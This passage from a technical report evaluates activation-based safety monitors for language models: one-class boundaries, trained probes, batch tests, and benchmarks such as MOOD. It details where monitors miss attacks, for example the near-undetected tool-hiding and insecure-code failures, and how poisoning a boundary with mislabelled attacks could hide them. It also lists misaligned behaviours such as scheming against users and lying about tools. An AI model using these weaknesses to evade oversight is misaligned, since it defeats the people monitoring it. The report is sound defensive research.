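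*Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which uses a model's internal activations to recognize machine-written text, bounds the false positive rate when the data changes after calibration. The rate exceeds its target by at most an amount that grows with the distance between the old and new distributions. Operators rarely know that distance in advance, but they can monitor the share of sessions flagged, which is a good estimate of the false positive rate because nearly all traffic is benign. If a detector set to a 1% false positive rate flags 3% of sessions, its calibration set is probably out of date.

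*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies a similar check in particle physics. The p-values for known background events should have been evenly spread, with 5% of them below 0.05. They were not evenly spread when the calibration events came from a neighbouring range of the data. Calibrating on background events from the same range as the tested events brought the share below 0.05 to 4.5%.

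The paper also corrected the original calibration by weighting its events. For a monitor, if Swahili makes up 1% of the calibration set but 5% of current traffic, each Swahili example should count about five times as much. Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no Swahili.

### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to study what happens when both harmful and harmless conversations differ from the training data. Developers have trained existing safety classifiers on so many known failures that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of failure to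 use as tests.

The classifier, or guard model, is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a conversation is safe. Feng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's last-token activations on safe training conversations and measured each new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from it. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of this distance. They chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

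They also tested perplexity, using a language model trained on the safe conversations. For every method, they set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

| Kind of conversation | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
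| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming against the user | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Steering users into harming themselves | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unseen failures alone, adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall from 31.3% to 38.1%. Jailbreaks account for more than a third of that gain, and the three failures involving tools or code still went almost entirely undetected.

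The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Mahalanobis distance raised average recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% it raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. (The same set of results gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% at the 1% threshold, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

Safety training seems to have made the guard model's activations more useful for detection. When the group measured Mahalanobis distance on the original Gemma model instead, average recall was only 39.4%. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fit an ellipsoid to an ordinary model's activations, although the model that writes a conversation may represent it differently from one that only reads it.

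Principal components help explain which failures the distance detects. In a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B, activations from familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and steering of users also fell near that line, so the distance helped relatively little in detecting them. Conversations involving tools or insecure code lay further from the line. Their recall had the largest relative gains, but it started at almost zero.

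Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to test how the monitor handles harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, and the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After the group added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian, the false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%.

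### Why 20 examples were enough

Safe English conversations probably vary very little in the direction that separates English from Swahili, so even a modest shift in that direction puts Swahili conversations far outside the ellipsoid. Adding a few Swahili examples increases the variance in that direction and stretches the ellipsoid towards them.

The size of the effect follows from the covariance formula. Suppose the detector has n examples, and the centre of a new group is at distance D from their mean. If the builder adds k examples at that centre and refits the Gaussian, the squared distance of the centre becomes

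nD² / (n + k + kD²)

This is always less than n/k, however large D is. The MOOD detector used only the safe part of 85,164 conversations, so with 20 additions n/k was at most 4,258, and the new distance was at most the square root of that, about 65. Feng and colleagues report that typical distances range from 50 to 100, so the centre of the Swahili group was no longer unusually far away. With one addition the upper bound on the distance would be about 292, and with five it would be about 131.

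Individual Swahili conversations also vary around their centre, which increases their distances and may explain the remaining 7.6%. Twenty examples can stretch the ellipsoid in at most 20 new directions. That is enough if translation moves most conversations in roughly the same direction, but not if a new kind of use scatters activations in hundreds of directions.

The stretched ellipsoid also accepts harmful activations that lie in the same direction. MOOD has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them. Mislabelling 20 similar attacks as benign could stretch the ellipsoid in the same way and hide that kind of attack from the detector.

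### Shifts nobody anticipated

The builder can add Swahili examples only after learning that they are missing. Suppose 0.5% of an operator's traffic switches to a new harmless use, and the detector flags 98% of it. The share of sessions flagged rises from 1% to about 1.5%, which adds nearly 5,000 alerts per million sessions. Reviewers can then label a few dozen of these alerts, and the builder can refit the detector. Refitting changes every score, so the builder also needs to reset the threshold using a fresh calibration set that includes the new use.

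Until then, raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more attacks elsewhere. Sending the alerts to a second check is safer if that check has enough capacity. A separate threshold for each cluster, like the per-cluster calibration described earlier, would confine the change to the affected traffic, but attackers could hide in that cluster while its threshold is raised.

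A new kind of attack that produces ordinary-looking activations causes no such rise in alerts. For example, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance missed more than 98% of MOOD's insecure-code conversations.

### Testing a whole batch

Some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless. A two-sample test compares a whole batch of traffic with a benign reference sample and tests whether both could come from the same distribution. Averaging over the batch makes small shifts easier to detect. If 10% of 1,500 requests move by one standard deviation in a known direction, the batch mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations, which is nearly four times the standard deviation of the batch mean.

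Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used such a test against people who copy a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Their statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, uses the same kind of Gaussian kernel as the one-class SVM:

average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

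If both samples come from the same distribution, the expected value is zero. Liu and colleagues compared benign batches with one another and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, so they needed no examples of attacks to set it. They tested batches of 1,500 queries from 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic.

| Method | Benign batches flagged | Recall, 5% attack queries | Recall, 10% | Recall, 25% |
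|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |

The Mahalanobis method scored queries separately before combining the scores. It had higher recall at 5%, but it also flagged far more benign batches, so the comparison isn't fair. The test used vectors from a text embedding model, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on activations.

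*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a test of this kind to a model's activations. On jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identified the directions responsible and found two nearly perpendicular groups, one of direct requests and one of requests embedded in elaborate instructions.

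*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that looks for small regions where the batch has more points than the reference predicts. It fits a few Gaussian bumps to the logarithm of the ratio between the batch and reference densities. It repeats the fit on many attack-free samples to measure how large a result chance alone can produce. The method can reveal a cluster of attacks in the middle of benign traffic, where distance from the mean is useless.

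Combining the p-values of individual sessions into a batch test can raise too many false alarms. The p-values are not independent, because an unlucky calibration set pushes all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues showed this problem with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With three times as many test points as calibration points, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them 20.5% of the time. Calibrating on whole benign batches, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this error.

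Batch tests are suited to detecting attackers who send many queries. Five per cent of 1,500 queries is 75, a plausible number for someone copying a model or probing a network, but not for someone who asks one question about a pathogen. If ten sessions in a million are dangerous and each moves by one standard deviation, it would take about 90 billion sessions to shift the batch mean by three standard errors. Harmless changes in what people ask would set off the test long before then. Grouping traffic by account makes the attacker's share much larger, but harmless accounts can also differ from the reference, for example because the owner writes only in Swahili.

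## Testing the boundary against trained probes

A one-class boundary is worth using only if it catches attacks that a trained probe would miss at the same false positive rate. It usually won't for familiar kinds of harm. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a linear probe easily beat every one-class method because it could use labelled attacks to find the direction in which the classes differ. A linear probe is also the simplest trained probe, and developers now train probes with curved boundaries and probes that combine evidence from a whole conversation.

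### Flat and curved probes

A quadratic probe adds a weighted sum of products of coordinates to the linear probe's score for an activation x:

f(x) = b + w·x + xᵀWx

Here W is a symmetric matrix of weights, and the boundary is curved. The Mahalanobis detector is a special case, since expanding its squared distance gives W = Σ⁻¹ and w = −2Σ⁻¹μ. A quadratic probe can therefore represent any ellipsoid that a one-class detector can, but training fits the shape to labels from both classes instead of to the spread of one class.

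Like a covariance matrix, W has millions of distinct entries. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by building the curved part from 64 learned directions uᵣ:

∑ᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ·x)²

With 5,120 coordinates, this takes about 328,000 numbers. The resulting boundary curves in at most 64 directions and stays straight in thousands of others, so it can't enclose a cloud of activations as an ellipsoid does. The group also added third, fourth and fifth powers in the same way.

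They trained these probes on harmful and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. The validation prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, and the test prompts came from WildGuardMix's separate test set. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Fifth-order, validation | Fifth-order, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 88.9 |
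| Qwen3 30B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 97.6 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 86.7 | 98.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 84.5 |

Curvature added at most 1.4 points on the test set, and almost nothing on Qwen3. Every probe scored between 9 and 13 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts. Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains than these averages on particular categories of harm, of up to 10%. The extra terms also require little additional computation, because the detector can stop after the linear part when the answer is already clear.

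### Probes that combine many tokens

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most. It first passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ, then computes

∑ⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / ∑ⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

The learned vector v gives each token a score, and q determines the token's weight in the average of these scores. Most attention probes compute several such averages, called heads, and add them.

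Long inputs can dilute these averages. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 1, all the others score 0, and each harmful token gets 22,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The weighted average is above 0.99 in a 1,000-token prompt but only about 0.2 in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest result.

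A recurrent probe instead carries a memory of fixed size through the conversation. One simple design, the minGRU, updates each entry of its memory m at token t by

mₜ = (1 − gₜ)mₜ₋₁ + gₜcₜ

The new content cₜ and the gate gₜ, a number between 0 and 1, both depend on the current activation. With the gate fixed at one half, the memory is the moving average described at the start of the report. A learned gate can stay near zero during filler and preserve earlier evidence for thousands of tokens. The score is a weighted sum of the memory, so the boundary for the current activation moves as the conversation goes on, and the probe may flag an activation after one history but accept it after another.

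### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe, a recurrent detector. A small network reduces each 5,120-coordinate activation to 64 features, and a minGRU with 128 memory entries combines them over time. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, roughly as many as one of the quadratic terms above.

The training data contain 52,387 conversations, totalling 2.1 billion tokens. About half came from deployment, a third from an automated attacker working in real or simulated computer environments, and the rest from two data vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. A language model divided each conversation into passages and labelled each passage by answering a fixed set of policy questions. It left a passage unlabelled when its answers led to different verdicts.

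The group chose thresholds that flagged at most 1% or 5% of benign validation conversations, then tested the probe on 6,282 new conversations and on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from a separate collection.

| Share of test cases flagged | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Conversations with a harmful passage | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Benign conversations | 0.98% | 5.44% |
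| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |

The 93.1% figure requires a threshold too loose for most services. At that threshold, the probe also flagged 10.8% of benign passages, mostly in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21% of the benign passages in those conversations and only 0.8% in wholly benign ones. Some of these flags may be correct, because the group found on inspection that many of the flagged passages seemed harmful despite their labels.

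Memory mainly helped the probe identify which passages in a conversation were harmful. At the 5% threshold, a probe without memory caught 92.7% of the conversations that contained harmful passages, but 83.3% of the passages themselves. Kimi K3, the best of three text classifiers at this threshold, caught 92.6% of the conversations and 72.7% of the passages. This comparison favours the probes because their training labels and the test labels came from the same labelling procedure, while the text classifiers had only a written policy and a single call per passage.

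On the isolated requests from CyberSecEval, all three text classifiers ranked requests better than the probe did at false positive rates below 10%. At the 5% threshold, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of benign ones, while the text classifier GLM-5.3 Flash caught 76.7% and flagged 3.3%. The text classifiers flagged at most 0.09% of the ordinary coding sessions.

The false positive rate of 5.44% averages over very different sources. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of benign conversations from the automated attacker, 6.9% from deployment, 9.6% from Handshake and 19.3% from Gray Swan, although the Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 points. An operator can't assume a rate near 5% on its own traffic.

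Training sources mattered even more. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the probe only on conversations from the automated attacker. Its AUROC at false-positive rates below 10% was 0.937 on new conversations of that kind, but 0.698 on deployment and vendor conversations. A version trained on a similar number of passages from all the sources scored 0.930 and 0.836 on the same two groups. Changes within the automated campaign, such as training on simulated tools and testing on real ones, lowered the AUROC by at most 0.029.

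The group also replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had already got past the model's own defences, and the probe flagged 1,195 of them. It missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe.

### Gemini and Claude under changes of context

Kramár and colleagues designed their tests around changes in context. They trained most of their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, with no very long inputs. The table compares three of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

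| | Linear, averaged | Attention | Attention, ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Reworded by a language model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
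| Short, about security | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn, about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Windows nearly solved the length problem without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Neither method helped much with reworded attacks or with multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included multi-turn attacks. Gemini missed fewer of both but flagged more harmless security questions.

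Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone.

The important change in Anthropic's classifiers was to judge each answer together with the request. An older system used one text classifier for requests and another for answers alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that judges the whole exchange. Testers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. The rate roughly halved, but two cases are too few to measure the new rate precisely.

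The linear probe at the front of Anthropic's later system needs very little extra computation to use this context, because every activation in the answer already depends on the request. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, so training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. The probe therefore doesn't have to treat a harmless opening as harmful. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions from the complete system. The system's refusal rate on production traffic was also less than a seventh of the 0.38% for an earlier generation. Both results are for the probe and text classifier together, so they don't show how the probe would perform alone.

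### Tests that reward recognizing the dataset

A detector can score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Researchers often take harmful prompts from AdvBench and benign ones from a general instruction dataset. The two datasets differ in subject, wording and length, and activations carry information about all three.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested how well harmful prompts can be detected from their text alone, without activations. Schwarz trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs in 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 ordinary instructions. It separated new AdvBench prompts from harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.976, and a version that used short character sequences scored 0.987. On harmful and harmless requests about the same topics, the two classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567. An activation detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on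 a broad test like the first one may therefore be detecting little more than vocabulary.

A difference in prompt length can make an uninformative detector look equally impressive. Suppose a detector flags a prompt when any token's score crosses a threshold, but the scores are pure noise and each has a 0.01% chance of crossing. If the attacks in a test are 20,000 tokens long and the benign prompts are 200, the detector flags 86% of the attacks and 2% of the benign prompts.

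A one-class boundary around benign use is especially vulnerable to these differences. Its score measures how unfamiliar an activation is, so any change of source counts as evidence of danger. If all the attacks come from a source missing from the benign examples, the test makes the detector look better than it is. Chen and colleagues' detector looked worse when harmless text came from new sources.

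Some of the tests above control for obvious confounds. Kramár and colleagues made their long attacks and long harmless prompts by surrounding a short request with code repositories, so a probe couldn't separate them by length. In the test set for the Iris Cyber Probe, about 55% of deployment conversations and 54% of the others were benign, so recognizing whether a conversation came from deployment would have helped very little in classifying it.

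### Matched pairs

Schwarz built 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. The main test uses 70 pairs in which every request is 20 to 38 words long.

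Schwarz built the probes from the usual broad data. For each of five models, the probe was the direction from the average activation on 100 ordinary instructions to the average on 100 AdvBench prompts. This closely follows the method in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Schwarz used a threshold intended to catch 95% of AdvBench prompts and applied it unchanged to the pairs.

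| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

At the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A builder who checked false positives only on XSTest would have concluded that the detector was ready for use.

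The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but that doesn't guarantee that a single threshold can separate harmful from harmless requests across pairs. If one pair scores 5 and 4 and another scores 3 and 2, the harmful request scores higher in both, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless request that scored 4. With new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still between 23% and 33%.

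Changing the shape of the boundary didn't solve the problem. Schwarz trained logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, and two classifiers with curved boundaries, a kernel classifier and a small neural network, on the same broad data. At their own thresholds, the three classifiers caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests and flagged 0% to 21% of the harmless ones. Logistic regression had a higher AUROC on the pairs than either curved classifier for all five models, by 0.017 to 0.153.

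Different training data helped much more. On three of the models, Schwarz fitted a linear discriminant (the shared-covariance probe described in the section on ellipsoids) to about 3,000 labelled requests in 43 categories. Its AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold set on separate data, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. The pooling and prompt format also changed, so the training data may not explain all of the improvement. Schwarz also chose this method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs.

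One of the study's experiments bears on the argument for low-variance directions, though the study didn't test a one-class boundary. Schwarz removed the directions that contained 90% of the variation in harmless requests and trained a probe on the rest. The probe's AUROC on the 70 pairs was only 0.38 to 0.63, so a detector that depends on the remaining directions may have trouble telling an attacker from a defender asking about the same topic.

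The pairs are synthetic and Schwarz was their only human reviewer, so the blocking rates don't predict rates in real traffic. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but found the two requests in a pair had the same form in only 72% of comparisons.

### When no boundary can separate the classes

Activations can be separable even when a detector's scores overlap. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models tested, and a flat boundary did as well as a curved one. The activations contained the distinction, but the direction learned from AdvBench missed much of it. Text-only classifiers trained on the pairs reached about 0.95, so some of the distinction was also in the wording.

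Where the activations do overlap, the limit applies to every shape. Let p be the density of dangerous activations and q the density of benign ones. Define the overlap as the total, over the whole space, of whichever density is smaller at each point. For any region that a detector flags,

recall − false positive rate ≤ 1 − overlap

The left side adds up p − q over the flagged region. It is largest when the region contains exactly the points where p exceeds q, and its maximum is one minus the overlap. If the overlap is 0.3, no box, ellipsoid or neural network can catch more than 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

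A trained probe can show that the overlap is smaller than it looked. On Mistral 7B, the direction from the broad data had an average error of 33% even with new thresholds, so the overlap could be as high as 0.66. Logistic regression trained on the pairs had an average error of 3.6%. Its recall therefore exceeded its false positive rate by about 93 percentage points, so the overlap for requests like these is probably below about 0.07. If flexible probes kept failing even with many matched examples, that would suggest real overlap at that layer and with that pooling method.

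In these pairs, the user states what they want to do. If attackers and defenders send the same words, the overlap is complete, and the operator needs other information to tell them apart. Schwarz suggests verified evidence of the user's role, authorization and ownership of the system.

### A test protocol

A builder can compare a one-class boundary with a trained probe as follows:

1. Choose the false positive rate the service can tolerate, and set both detectors' thresholds on the same benign calibration set.
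2. Pair each test attack with a harmless request of similar topic, length and format, from the same source where possible. Run a text-only classifier on the same test. If it does nearly as well as the activation detectors, the test says little about what activations add.
3. Leave whole kinds of harm out of training. For example, train the probe on ransomware and password theft, test both detectors on industrial sabotage, and then rotate the kinds. Choose layers, cluster counts and other settings without using the omitted kind.
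4. Leave out whole benign domains as well, such as a language, a profession or a product, and report the false positive rate for each one separately.
5. Report recall at the intended false positive rate, together with the rate that the test set actually produced.
6. Give confidence intervals for both rates and for the difference between the detectors on the same conversations.

Confidence intervals matter most for low false positive rates. Llama's probe flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but the 95% interval runs up to 1.5%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent benign sessions without a flag. The builder needs to keep related conversations together when resampling the data, because ten versions of one attack aren't ten independent tests. Small sets can also make differences look more meaningful than they are. The rates for multi-turn security conversations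 in the Gemini study are all multiples of 1/61, so 11.5% and 3.3% probably represent seven and two flagged conversations.

The protocol measures performance on data collected in advance. Boundaries fitted to ordinary data are not guaranteed to work against users or models that adapt to them.

The last comparison is between the probe alone and the probe and boundary together, at the same total false positive rate. Adding a distance score to a guard model raised recall on unseen failures in the MOOD tests, so a boundary that performs worse than the probe on its own may still be useful alongside it. Suppose allocating half the allowed false positives to the boundary lowers the probe's recall on familiar attacks by 4 percentage points and raises the combined recall on unfamiliar ones by 20. The pair then catches more attacks overall if more than one in six attacks are unfamiliar. A builder who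 considers unfamiliar attacks more dangerous could accept the trade even if they make up a smaller share.
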